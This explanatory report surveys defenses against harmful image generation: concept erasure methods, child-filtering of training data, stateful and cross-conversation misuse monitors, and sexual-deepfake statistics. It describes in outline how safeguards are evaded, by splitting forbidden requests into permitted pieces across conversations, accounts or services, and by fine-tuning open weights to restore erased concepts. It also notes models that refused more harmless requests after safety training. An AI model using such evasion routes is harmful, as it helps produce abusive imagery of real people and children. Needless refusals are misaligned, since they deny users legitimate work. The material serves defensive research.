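Nie and colleagues designed a method called COGFD to remove a combination from the model itself. First, a language model is given a combination, such as "kids drink wine", and its theme, underage drinking. It lists other combinations that express the same theme, such as a minor drinking alcohol, and splits each combination into its parts (for example, kid, drink and wine). A second language model checks the list and sends back corrections. In one case, the list included "youth drinks beverage", and the second model changed this to alcoholic beverages. Without this change, the method would also have trained the image model not to draw teenagers with drinks like lemonade.

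COGFD then fine-tunes the image model, which means training it further. The model is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, and at each step it predicts which part of the unfinished picture is noise. COGFD compares these predictions with those of a frozen copy of the original model. For a description p, the distance between the two models is

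D(p) = Σ ‖ε_new(x, p, t) − ε_old(x, p, t)‖

Here x is the unfinished picture, t is the step, and ε_new and ε_old are the noise predictions of the changed and original models. The bars denote the size of the difference, and the sum covers only the early steps. If D(p) is zero, the two models make the same noise predictions for the description at those steps.

Training then tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

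L = α × exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) × exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

The combination is m, its parts are c₁ to cₖ, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the model's treatment of "kids drink wine" moves away from the original. The second term grows if the model's treatment of kids, drinking or wine changes.

The two terms are far from symmetrical. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1. Before training, every distance is zero, so the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Pushing the combination away can lower the loss by at most 0.1, while the penalty for disturbing the parts has no upper limit. Suppose D(m) reaches 3. If the parts have moved by 0.05 in total, the loss falls to about 0.95. If they have moved by 0.2, it rises to about 1.10. For a single combination, training can lower the loss only if the parts move by less than about 0.105 in total.

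The sum covers only early steps because these settle the large features of a picture, such as its structure, while later steps fill in detail. Whether a child and a glass of wine appear together depends mostly on the large features. Nie and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on different quarters of the process and measuring the result with CLIP scores, which rate how well a picture matches a text.

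| Steps used in fine-tuning | Match with the combination | Match with the single parts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| First quarter | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| Second quarter | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| Third quarter | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| Last quarter | 30.97 | 30.24 |

A good method lowers the scores in the middle column without changing those in the right column. Using the first quarter of the steps did this much better than using the other quarters. Using only the first hundredth worked almost as well, with a score of 23.09 for the combination.

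The results also depended on the list. When Nie and colleagues didn't split the combination into parts, its score fell slightly further, to 20.77, but the score for the parts dropped to 25.02. When they left out combinations with equivalent meanings, the combination's score fell only to 27.72.

### How well it worked in its designers' tests

For each of ten harmful themes, Nie and colleagues used COGFD and five older erasure methods to erase one combination each, then tested the models on 99 other combinations with the same theme. People judged 495 pictures per theme. In all ten themes, the models treated with COGFD produced far fewer inappropriate pictures than those treated with the older methods.

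This comparison favors COGFD in two ways. The older methods had no list, so the test partly measures the value of having one. Also, ChatGPT 4 generated the test combinations and GPT-4 wrote COGFD's lists, so the test combinations may resemble the training ones more than real users' requests would.

Another test measured how much erasing a combination damages its parts. The researchers erased pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, until the model no longer produced them. They then asked for other pictures with the same object or the same style. A classifier recognized the object in 98.8% of pictures before erasure, 93.7% after erasure with COGFD, and 47.5% after erasure with ESD, an older method. For the style, the figures were 92.2% with COGFD and 41.1% with ESD. ESD removed the pairs largely by destroying their parts, which amounts to banning both the object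 and the style.

### The TwoHamsters test

Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results when they applied COGFD and eight other methods to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), using the ten pairs with the most prompts in TwoHamsters. The table shows some of the results. As before, the conditional defense rate counts only pictures in which both concepts appeared.

| Method | Defense rate | Conditional defense rate | Both concepts drawn | Single concepts drawn |
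|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SDXL) | 22.75% | 6.22% | 81.28% | 95.93% |
| Negative prompt | 34.12% | 9.82% | 71.44% | 94.47% |
| COGFD | 37.57% | 11.78% | 69.64% | 95.44% |
| ESD | 39.87% | 14.89% | 66.85% | 93.31% |
| KSCU | 44.62% | 13.13% | 61.00% | 91.32% |

COGFD reduced the share of harmful pictures by roughly a fifth, from about 77% to 62%. If attempts were independent, a user who tried three times would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful picture. A negative prompt, which is extra text listing what the model should leave out, did nearly as well without changing the weights.

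The conditional rate is a harsh measure of COGFD, though, because COGFD is supposed to keep the two concepts apart. A picture without both, which would show a lack of skill in an ordinary model, is a success for COGFD provided the model can still draw each concept alone. About 11 of the 15 points that COGFD added to the defense rate came from drawing the two concepts together less often. It hardly affected single concepts, and its rate for harmless pairs barely changed, from 89.80% to 89.62%. So COGFD had the effect its loss function was designed to produce, but only weakly.

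KSCU had the highest overall defense rate of the nine methods, but it failed on 8.7% of prompts for one permitted concept, compared with 4.1% for unmodified SDXL. Zhang and colleagues write that KSCU lost the most on permitted concepts, but their own results show a larger loss for RECE, which drew only 86.48% of single concepts. Seven of the ten researchers who built TwoHamsters also developed KSCU, so an independent test of KSCU would be useful.

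It is hard to judge how much COGFD harms unrelated pairs, because the reported baseline looks too high. Zhang and colleagues report that unmodified SDXL drew both concepts of such pairs 88.52% of the time and that this fell to 74.48% after COGFD. On those figures, COGFD damaged unrelated pairs more than the pair it was erasing. But elsewhere in the paper, SDXL draws both concepts for only 76.78% of all the harmful pairs, and for 81.28% of the ten used here. Against a baseline of 76.78%, the loss would be about two points.

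### Does the base model explain the gap?

Nie and colleagues tested COGFD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on SDXL, a later and larger model. Zhang and colleagues attribute their weak result partly to the change of model, because researchers had tuned most erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Other work partly supports them. *AEGIS* (2026) compared erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. All of them were less robust on 2.1 at erasing Van Gogh's style or churches, and the paper suggests that the newer model's different text encoder and training data left its concepts more entangled. For nudity, however, two older methods did slightly better on 2.1, probably because its developers had already removed many explicit pictures from the training data. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) built an erasure method on SDXL-Turbo, a faster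 version of SDXL. They report that its success rate at erasing four single concepts was, on average, 36 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. If the figure is right, SDXL-family models are not inherently resistant to erasure, and methods designed for them can do much better.

The base model also affects how much an erasure method has left to do. On the TwoHamsters prompts, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws both concepts only 48% of the time, so it already avoids the harmful picture for 58.71% of prompts.

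But a harder base model would presumably make every method worse, and COGFD also lost its lead over ESD. It had beaten ESD easily on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but ESD had a slightly higher defense rate on SDXL. The two studies also used different prompts and judges. Zhang and colleagues used an automated judge and prompts that a language model had written to bring out the harm, while Nie and colleagues had people judge the pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested erasure only on SDXL, so the base model is only a plausible partial explanation. Running COGFD on both base models with the same prompts would separate these explanations.

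Researchers also disagree about which steps to change. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, which introduced KSCU, advise against fine-tuning on early steps. When they restricted ESD to the first 70% of steps, its erasure improved slightly, but its FID, a measure of how far its pictures are from real ones (lower is better), rose from 15.4 to 69.7. Restricting ESD to the last 70% left the score at 15.2. They argue that the details that define a concept do not exist yet in the early steps, so training on those steps distorts the basic structure of every picture.

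COGFD trains on early steps and has no such collapse. Its FID was 14.91, against 14.55 for the original model. The second term of its loss, which preserves the individual concepts, may prevent the collapse. The different targets may also matter, since KSCU's central example is nudity, which depends on detail, whereas COGFD keeps two objects apart, which depends on layout.

### Side effects of erasure

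Even a single concept is hard to erase from a model. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 descriptions of everyday objects in different sizes, colors and materials. After a broad category such as vehicles was erased, members of the category still appeared in more than 80% of cases in six categories. Erasing "red car", a combination of a color and an object, also made the model worse at drawing red buses. The model drew the concepts it was supposed to keep about 92% of the time before erasure and between 53% and 68% of the time afterwards, depending on the method and the program that checked the pictures.

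COGFD's list partly addresses the first problem, because it names many versions of the forbidden theme. Saha and colleagues also found that erasing narrower concepts one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, which may help any method that works from a list.

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) examines how erasing nudity from an image model affects permitted combinations. The researchers applied 17 erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then requested harmless scenes, such as a green banana and a brown dog. The most aggressive method, EraseDiff, removed nudity from every test picture, but the share of pictures that correctly showed two requested objects fell from 35.1% to 0.3%. A gentle method, SPM, kept this share at 32.3% but removed nudity in only 59% of cases. The researchers describe this trade-off as consistent. ACE came close to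 avoiding it, with 99.5% of nudity removed and 34.3% of two-object pictures correct, but the model got worse at placing objects where the prompt specified.

Some newer methods steer each generation without changing the weights. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of word relations to recognize that a poodle is a mammal, so that erasing mammals also erases poodles. On the test by Saha and colleagues, this lowered a measure of how often the erased category survived, from 29.54 to 10.02. The method removes one concept from a scene that contains several and tries to keep the others as they were, so it does not erase combinations, despite the paper's title. A service that used it on a child with a wine bottle would have to decide in advance which of the two to remove.

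### Why removing only the forbidden pictures is not enough

A more radical approach is to keep the model from learning the combination at all. Deleting every training picture of the combination does not work, because an image model can combine things it has only seen separately, as it does when it draws an astronaut on a horse. In a similar example from Nie and colleagues, a model that has forgotten Superman can still draw someone very like him by combining a man, blue tights and a red cape.

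The consequences are most serious for child sexual abuse material. Creţu and colleagues point out that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content might combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse material. To prevent this by filtering, a developer has to remove either the pictures of children or the adult sexual content. The child-safety organization Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human therefore advise developers to keep children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

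The advice is a combination rule applied to a dataset. A developer may train a model on depictions of children or on adult sexual content, but not on both. If the filtering works, the resulting model in effect has a blanket ban on whichever kind was filtered out.

Creţu and colleagues chose to test the removal of children because "child", with its clear age limit of 18, is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Removing all people would be safer still, but few users want an image generator that cannot draw a person. GLIDE, an early model, lost that ability after its developers filtered people out.

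### Training models with and without children

Nobody can legally or ethically test such a defense by trying to make abuse material, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. They trained image models from scratch on two collections of captioned pictures, one of 2.3 million and one of 34.3 million. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on only the pictures in which an automated filter had detected no children. The two models started from the same weights and received their pictures in the same order, so that any difference would come from the filtering.

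The filter deleted about 27% of each collection but missed some pictures of children. The researchers estimate that about 9,800 such pictures remained in the smaller collection and about 519,000 in the larger one. Their estimates also imply that only about a quarter of the pictures deleted from the smaller collection, and two-fifths of those deleted from the larger, showed a child.

People then rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses. Filtering lowered their confidence by more than two points on a seven-point scale, but the filtered models still produced such pictures fairly often. If a picture counts as a success when the rater was at least slightly confident, a user needed 12 tries with the smaller filtered model and 9 with the larger one for a 95% chance of at least one success. The success rates per try were therefore somewhat over 20%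 and about 30%. More determined attempts reduced the number of tries to 9 for the smaller model and 7 for the larger.

Filtering also raised the children's average apparent age, from 7.6 to 15.0 years with the smaller collection and from 7.4 to 15.4 with the larger one. This may matter, because some offenders prefer younger children and some US states impose harsher penalties for material showing them. The pictures are still unacceptable, because a fifteen-year-old is a child under both the experiment's definition and US law.

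Creţu and colleagues infer from the two collections that filtering would protect even less in commercial models, which train on billions of pictures. The comparison gives some support for this, but the collections differed in more than size. The filter also worked less well on the larger one, where about 2% of the remaining pictures showed children, compared with about 0.6% in the smaller one.

### Closed and open-weight models

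How much these results matter depends on who controls the model. With a closed model, users send requests to the provider's service and never receive the weights. The provider can add filters, record blocked requests and suspend accounts, so a defense that only makes each attempt less likely to succeed still has some value. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters. Nobody counts the attempts or checks the output, and users can train the model further on their own pictures.

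Creţu and colleagues express the difference as a condition for a secure model:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to modify the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of tries needed for a likely success. The developer chooses t_max, how long the defense should hold, which could be decades. If users cannot modify a closed model, t₁ is zero and the defense has to make Q very large. With an open-weight model, the defense also has to make t₁ large, so that restoring the missing ability takes about as much work as training a new model.

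Filtering met neither condition. Nine or twelve tries take little time, and further training almost completely undid the filtering's effect. Afterwards, the filtered models needed at most one more try than the unfiltered ones and drew children who looked only about three years older. When the researchers adapted the models to draw one particular child, filtering made no significant difference to how recognizable the child was. They conclude that child filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Some closed services also let customers fine-tune their models, so the stricter condition applies to them.

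A better child detector would not solve the problem for open-weight models. To imitate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues used a model trained before a certain Pokémon character existed. The original model could not draw the character. After further training it could, and 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses, as requested. The model had learned a new concept and combined it with one it already knew, which the filter was supposed to prevent.

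This result also bears on concept erasure. Nie and colleagues argue that changing the weights makes a model safer to release, because users cannot simply switch the protection off, as they can with a separate filter. This is also an advantage over steering, since Xiahou and colleagues note that anyone who downloads a model can leave out an external steering module. The three modules they measured also slow generation by 14% to 126%. But their assumptions exclude responsibility for what people do by modifying the released weights. If further training can add a concept that a model never learned, there is little reason to think it cannot restore one that a developer has suppressed.

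### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes other things that tend to appear in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues asked the filtered models for playgrounds, mothers and women. Playgrounds became harder to generate with the larger collection, which contained only pictures with a detected face. Most playground pictures in that collection probably include a child, so few would survive the filter. The smaller collection had many pictures without people, and the model trained on it could still generate playgrounds.

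Pictures of mothers became, if anything, easier to generate, but the mothers looked older. With the larger collection, mothers and women also looked more like paintings and less like photographs. The filter had deleted pictures of women with children, which left an unrepresentative sample of women. Standard measures of overall picture quality mostly did not change significantly, so a developer who relied on them would probably have missed these effects.

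Mistaken deletions caused some of the damage. A filter with fewer false alarms prevented the change in mothers' apparent age with the larger collection, but made playgrounds harder to generate with the smaller one. Creţu and colleagues expect bigger datasets to make the missing subjects easier to generate again, but not to correct the bias in how those subjects look, because a bigger dataset can be just as unrepresentative.

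### What glasses can stand in for

The experiment shows that a model with few examples of children can still combine a child with something it learned mostly from other images. Glasses are a reasonable stand-in for nudity when testing this one general ability, because both can change how recognizable a child is and a model can learn both from pictures of adults.

The glasses test does not show how often a filtered model would produce abuse material. Glasses are a small object in a fixed place on a face, while sexual content involves bodies, poses and sometimes several people, and may not show a face at all. That combination is probably harder for a model to produce, so a filter that fails to prevent glasses might be more effective against abuse material. The test may also overstate the risk because it counted a picture as a success even when the rater was only slightly confident, and an offender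 might reject such a picture.

Conversely, a developer cannot use a good result on glasses as proof of safety. People who want abuse material may spend days trying to produce it and pool their resources, and no experiment can try every method they might use. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify how well the stand-in matches the real harm. Their conclusion about open-weight models depends less on that match, because it rests mainly on the finding that further training can supply a missing concept.

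### Real people and nudity

Nudity combined with a real identity is a worse fit for both methods than children combined with sexual content. COGFD needs a combination that the model treats differently from similar permitted content. A nude photograph of a real woman can look the same as one of an invented woman, so pushing the model away from one also pushes it away from the other. COGFD also has to preserve each part separately, but nudity never appears without a body. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) suggests that nudity is hard to erase because it is a combination of cues such as posture and the amount of exposed skin.

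Data filtering has a similar problem. A developer could remove nudity from the training data but could hardly remove all real people, since ordinary photographs are full of them. Removing a particular person would not help much either, because a private individual's likeness usually comes from a photograph uploaded later. That leaves only nudity to remove, which a service that permits it cannot do. Even a service that forbids nudity should not rely on filtering alone. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures that a classifier had scored as probably explicit, yet later researchers still got explicit pictures from the model. Friedrich and colleagues found that training without any pictures labeled unsafe reduced unsafe output but did not eliminate it.

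Newer training methods try to avoid discarding data. *Pristine Models* (2026) trains on all the pictures but encourages the model to store what it learns from unsafe ones in a component that the developer can remove. It aims for a model as safe as one trained only on the safe pictures, with the picture quality that comes from the full collection. That safety target is sensible for single concepts, such as weapons or celebrities, but too low for combinations, because a model trained only on safe pictures can still combine their contents in an unsafe way.

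*Position*, in its discussion of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, lists this as an open problem called "concept fusion": whether developers can selectively stop a model from combining high-risk concepts. It suggests new architectures and training methods, as well as research on whether partial filtering helps. One proposal is to keep sensitive material in a separate store that the developer can disconnect, but somebody would still have to sort the pictures correctly, and some, such as medical images of children, belong both in that store and outside it.

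## What if the parts arrive in separate requests?

Suppose an image service permits nudity, and two users each ask it for a nude version of the person in an earlier picture. One picture shows a woman the service invented, and the other is an uploaded photograph of a user's neighbor. Only the nude image of the neighbor would break a rule against nonconsensual intimate imagery, but the two requests are worded identically, so a filter that receives only the current request has to treat them alike.

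Blocking at random does not help when violations and permitted requests look the same. A filter that blocks these requests with probability q catches a share q of the violations and wrongly blocks the same share of the permitted requests. Its recall therefore equals its false alarm rate at any threshold, so catching 99% of the violations means also blocking 99% of the permitted requests.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models in *Reflections and Fragments* (2026). If a request is harmless after one history but completes something harmful after another, a filter without memory cannot prevent every harmful completion and still answer the request when it is harmless. A filter that reads the last ten requests can still fail, because the photograph may have arrived eleven requests ago. The proof covers the worst case, but many real requests contain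 some trace of their purpose, so a filter without memory can still catch some of the harmful ones.

### The Chinese Wall

Computer security faced the same problem long before image generators existed. Financial firms use the term "Chinese Wall" for the barrier between employees who advise competing clients. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash turned this barrier into a formal policy for computer systems. Under their policy, the files an employee may open depend on the files they have already opened, whereas many access rules give each employee a fixed list.

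The policy groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict classes. Let H be the set of companies whose files an employee has opened. The employee may open a file about company c if

c ∈ H, or no company in H is in the same conflict class as c

Suppose Bank A and Bank B compete, and an oil company competes with neither. Anna, a consultant, has not opened any files yet.

| Step | Anna's history (H) | File she asks for | Result |
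|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Bank A | Allowed |
| 2 | Bank A | Oil company | Allowed |
| 3 | Bank A, oil company | Bank B | Refused |

Anna's colleague Ben has opened only the oil company's file, so he may open Bank B's, even though the system refused Anna the same request. Anna could have opened Bank B's file at the start, but then the system would have refused her Bank A's.

Anna and Ben could still pool what they know. If Anna copied Bank A's figures into the oil company's file, Ben could read them there and would have information about both banks. Brewer and Nash therefore barred employees from writing to one company's file after reading identifiable information about another company. This prevents leaks through the computer system, but Anna can still tell Ben the figures in person.

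An image service could keep a similar history of attributes, such as whether the user has uploaded a real person's photograph. This would be harder for the service than for the firm, which has labeled its files in advance and normally has one login for each employee. The service has to infer what each request contributes, and a user may have several accounts.

### How much the service has to remember

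The Chinese Wall policy requires a record of only the companies' names, not the contents of their files. La Malfa and colleagues study a similar record, which they call a watchman. The system updates this record with each request, and the record has to distinguish histories after which an answer is safe from those after which it is not. The researchers prove that a system with such a record can avoid every failure and still answer harmless requests, under some further assumptions, including that the useful answers are themselves safe to give.

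If m parts matter, an exact record may need 2ᵐ possible states, one for each set of parts the user might already have. For 20 parts, this is about a million states, but if the provider knows which parts matter, it only has to store 20 bits, one for each part.

Deciding whether a new request completes something harmful can be much harder. If any subset of N stored items could be the harmful one, and the provider can only test subsets one by one, it may need 2ᴺ tests. A single test of the whole collection is enough if adding an item never makes a harmful collection harmless. The rule about intimate images has this property except that a record of consent can make a forbidden picture permitted, so the service should check consent separately.

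Small error rates also add up over a long history. La Malfa and colleagues show that the chance of a failure over N requests is at most N times the record's worst-case miss rate. If that rate is 1%, the limit is 20% after 20 requests.

### Parts spread over one conversation

Some pictures are harmful only when seen together. A Nazi children's book from 1936 shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later picture, the couple are poor, and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each scene is fairly ordinary by itself, but together they imply that the lawyer ruined his clients.

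In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether current image models would draw stories of this kind. They adapted 55 stories from posts on the online forum 4chan, each with two to five pictures, and ran them in English and Chinese on five models from Google and OpenAI. The models failed to produce a complete set of pictures in only 2.2% to 6.2% of attempts. Human reviewers judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories hateful, depending on the model. The two lowest rates were mostly due to garbled Chinese lettering, so a model's inability again looked like safety. For instance, reviewers judged 99.0% of GPT Image 1.5's English stories hateful, but 66.1% of its Chinese ones.

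Leng and colleagues then compared a monitor that reads the whole conversation with filters that examine the finished pictures joined into one image. Before the service draws each new picture, the monitor sends every request so far to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model from Google. If the model detects hateful intent, the service blocks the request and ends the session.

| Evidence | Method | Recall | False alarm rate |
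|---|---|---|---|
| Finished pictures | Q16, an image safety filter | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Finished pictures | Gemini, immediate verdict | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Finished pictures | Gemini, description before verdict | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| All requests so far | Gemini | 97.3% | 1.8% |
| All requests and an uploaded first picture | Gemini | 92.6% | 0% |

The monitor did much better than the picture filters, but the 97.3% comes from a small test. The monitor missed 3 of 110 hateful sequences and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. With so few mistakes, the actual rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. If 1% of conversations were violations and the measured rates held, about 35% of the conversations the monitor stopped would be violations.

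The test also does not isolate the benefit of remembering earlier requests. Leng and colleagues paired each hateful story with a harmless look-alike. In one published pair, the last request of the hateful version contains a cruel remark about some children, while the harmless version has a friendly remark about hiking instead. A filter that read only the last request might have caught the hateful story. Running the same model on the last request alone would show how much the earlier requests add, and the strictest test would use pairs whose last requests are identical.

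A provider can also train the model itself to resist harmful requests spread over a conversation. La Malfa and colleagues did this for text by training an attacker and a defender against each other. On one set of unfamiliar harmful objectives, the attacks' success rate against a Qwen model fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a Gemma model, the attacks' success rate fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Part of the gain, especially for Gemma, may come from general caution rather than better judgment. This kind of training also needs to reward usefulness to discourage needless refusals.

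Deployed image services have had failures too. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) reported, citing the BBC, that a British security startup had found weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards against such images.

### Several conversations and several accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation has no evidence from the user's other conversations. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that this limits any filter that judges answers separately. A forbidden text can be split into smaller pieces that are each permitted, down to single letters. A user can collect the pieces in separate conversations and put them together, even if the filter judged every piece correctly.

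The argument is limited, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, because the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. Someone who assembles a text from single letters already knows the text, so the model has contributed nothing. The practical risk depends on how much of the difficult part the permitted answers supply. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of relying on a better classifier.

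To monitor a user across conversations, the provider needs a record tied to the account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue for such records in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They used 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse to answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, and splitting the questions into harmless-looking parts raised that to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the increase is still large.

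Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a short record of this kind. Experts list the parts that each harmful objective requires. After every conversation, a language model marks which parts the user has obtained, and the record keeps every mark. The system flags the user once the record contains a chosen share of the parts. The test had 336 cases and covered two kinds of harmful objective, neither involving images.

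| What the detector uses | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 44.6% | 1.8% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 4.2% |
| List of parts obtained | 75.0% | 3.6% |

(The false alarm rates follow from Isak and Dressman's other figures, which fit a test with 168 harmful and 168 harmless cases.)

Keeping a record of earlier conversations made a large difference, though the form of the record mattered much less. With the list of parts, the monitor caught five more harmful cases than with the 20 messages, and raised one fewer false alarm. But the list works only for objectives that an expert has already broken down. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) assumes, more realistically, that nobody can give the monitor a complete list of harmful aims. It also gives no credit for flags that come too early, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging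 every user at the first request.

Isak and Dressman assume that each person uses one account. To connect several accounts, they suggest evidence such as payment details, device fingerprints and internet addresses. These can also connect innocent people. A family may share a payment card, and hundreds of students may share a school's internet address. If the provider merged the students' records, requests from unrelated people could look like one person's plan. Two people who cooperate from separate homes, like Anna and Ben, may leave no such evidence.

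### Several services

The parts can also come from different companies' models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed this by combining a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. The capable model did only harmless work. In a test involving explicit pictures in unrealistic settings, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 each succeeded at most 2% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 30% of the time. Jones and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. These models are now old, and the exact rates matter little today because newer open-weight models are more capable and need less help. But testing each model separately can still miss what the two can do together.

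A defender would need a record that covers both services. Competing companies would have to share information about their users, or at least be able to recognize each other's pictures. Even this would not help if the user finished the work with an open-weight model on a private computer.

The service that supplied the harmless part may not have made a mistake. A picture of a clothed adult breaks no combination rule, and almost everyone who asks for one has an innocent purpose. To make sure that nobody could later turn its pictures into nudes, the service would have to impose a blanket ban on realistic pictures of people.

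### When the finished picture is enough

An output filter does not need the earlier requests if the whole violation is visible in the finished picture. If a user builds up a scene of underage drinking over ten edits, the child and the alcohol are both in the tenth picture, so the filter can check it as if it came from a single request.

A filter can detect nudity from the picture alone, but it may need the uploaded photograph to recognize that the face belongs to a real person. The service therefore has to keep the photograph, or at least a note that the conversation includes a real person, until the conversation ends.

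To detect a hateful story told across several pictures, a filter must examine all of them in order. If the user finishes a picture elsewhere, the original service's filter never receives the finished version. A platform where the user later posts it can examine it, but usually doesn't have the requests that led to it.

### The costs of keeping a history

A history of requests for sexual pictures is sensitive even if every request was permitted. Together with uploaded photographs, it could reveal a user's sexual interests and other people's identities, and a data breach would expose both. The provider can reduce this risk by storing short marks instead of full conversations. But it then cannot search old conversations for a newly discovered combination, and a user who appeals a flag may be unable to show what the conversation was about.

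Text takes little storage, but rereading it takes computing power. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each new request will have read 15 requests by the end of a five-request conversation, and 5,050 by the end of a 100-request one. Keeping a running record avoids most of this rereading, but the record may leave out something that matters later.

The harm to innocent users may be the biggest drawback. Suppose a service has a million users and one in a thousand is assembling something harmful. With the detection and false-positive rates of Isak and Dressman's list, the service would flag 750 of those 1,000 people and about 36,000 innocent ones. The real number of innocent people flagged could be lower, because the harmless cases in the test included failed attempts at misuse. Even so, a flag can justify a closer look but not an automatic suspension.

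A permanent record of a user's requests also becomes less fair over time. Suppose a forbidden combination has two parts, and an innocent user has a 5% chance of requesting each part in any given month. If the requests are independent, the chance that the user has requested both is 0.25% after one month and about 50% after two years. Deleting entries after a month would keep the chance low, but someone with a harmful purpose could wait a month before requesting the second part.

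For nude pictures of real people, a provider can avoid most of these drawbacks. The nudity and the likeness must appear in the same picture, so if the user combines them on the provider's own service, a record that lasts as long as the conversation is usually enough. If the user combines them elsewhere, even a permanent record of the user's requests may contain only permitted pictures of clothed people.

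## What do the data on sexual deepfakes show?

A sexual deepfake is a nude or sexual picture or video made or altered with AI to look like a particular person. Celebrities were the best-known early targets. In January 2024, deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the company blocked some searches for her name, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. MrDeepFakes, a website for deepfake videos of mostly famous women, closed in 2025. More recent data mostly concern people who are not famous.

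Nobody can count all sexual deepfakes, because those made and kept in private leave no public record. There are four kinds of partial data. Incident databases collect events from news reports. Hotlines count what people report to them and what their own analysts find. Surveys ask a sample of people about their experiences. Audits either test what tools will do or record what users ask the tools to do.

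Suppose a student uses an app to make 20 nude pictures of a classmate and sends them around the school, where 150 students hear about them. The classmate reports the pictures to a hotline, and a local newspaper covers the case.

| Data | What it counts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Events in the news | 1 |
| Hotline | Reports | 1 |
| Hotline | Images | 20 |
| Survey of the whole school | Students who know they are victims | 1 |
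| Survey of the whole school | Students who know of a case | 150 |
| Audit | Apps that make such pictures | 1 |

The last column adds up to 174, but there was only one victim. The rows can't be meaningfully compared with each other either, because if the classmate had not contacted the hotline and the newspaper had missed the story, the first three counts would be zero and the others would be the same.

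### Incidents in the news

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news articles. One of its entries, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), covers an entire audit of the AI platform Hugging Face. The auditors tested nine image models, reviewed nearly 500 apps and recorded more than 1,000 user requests, including hundreds to undress or sexualize somebody. The case at the school could also become one entry, which would count as much as the entire audit.

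The number of entries also depends on what journalists find newsworthy, and they tend to favor cases involving celebrities or new technology over familiar kinds of cases, like those at schools. Such a database is useful for noticing new kinds of harm but is a poor measure of how common they are.

### One hotline, four trends

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. The growth it found in AI-generated material in 2025 depends on what is counted. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can contain many files. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts images and videos together, and Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* counts only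 videos.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up 265-fold |
| Still images | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | down 35% |

(The approximate figures follow from the others.)

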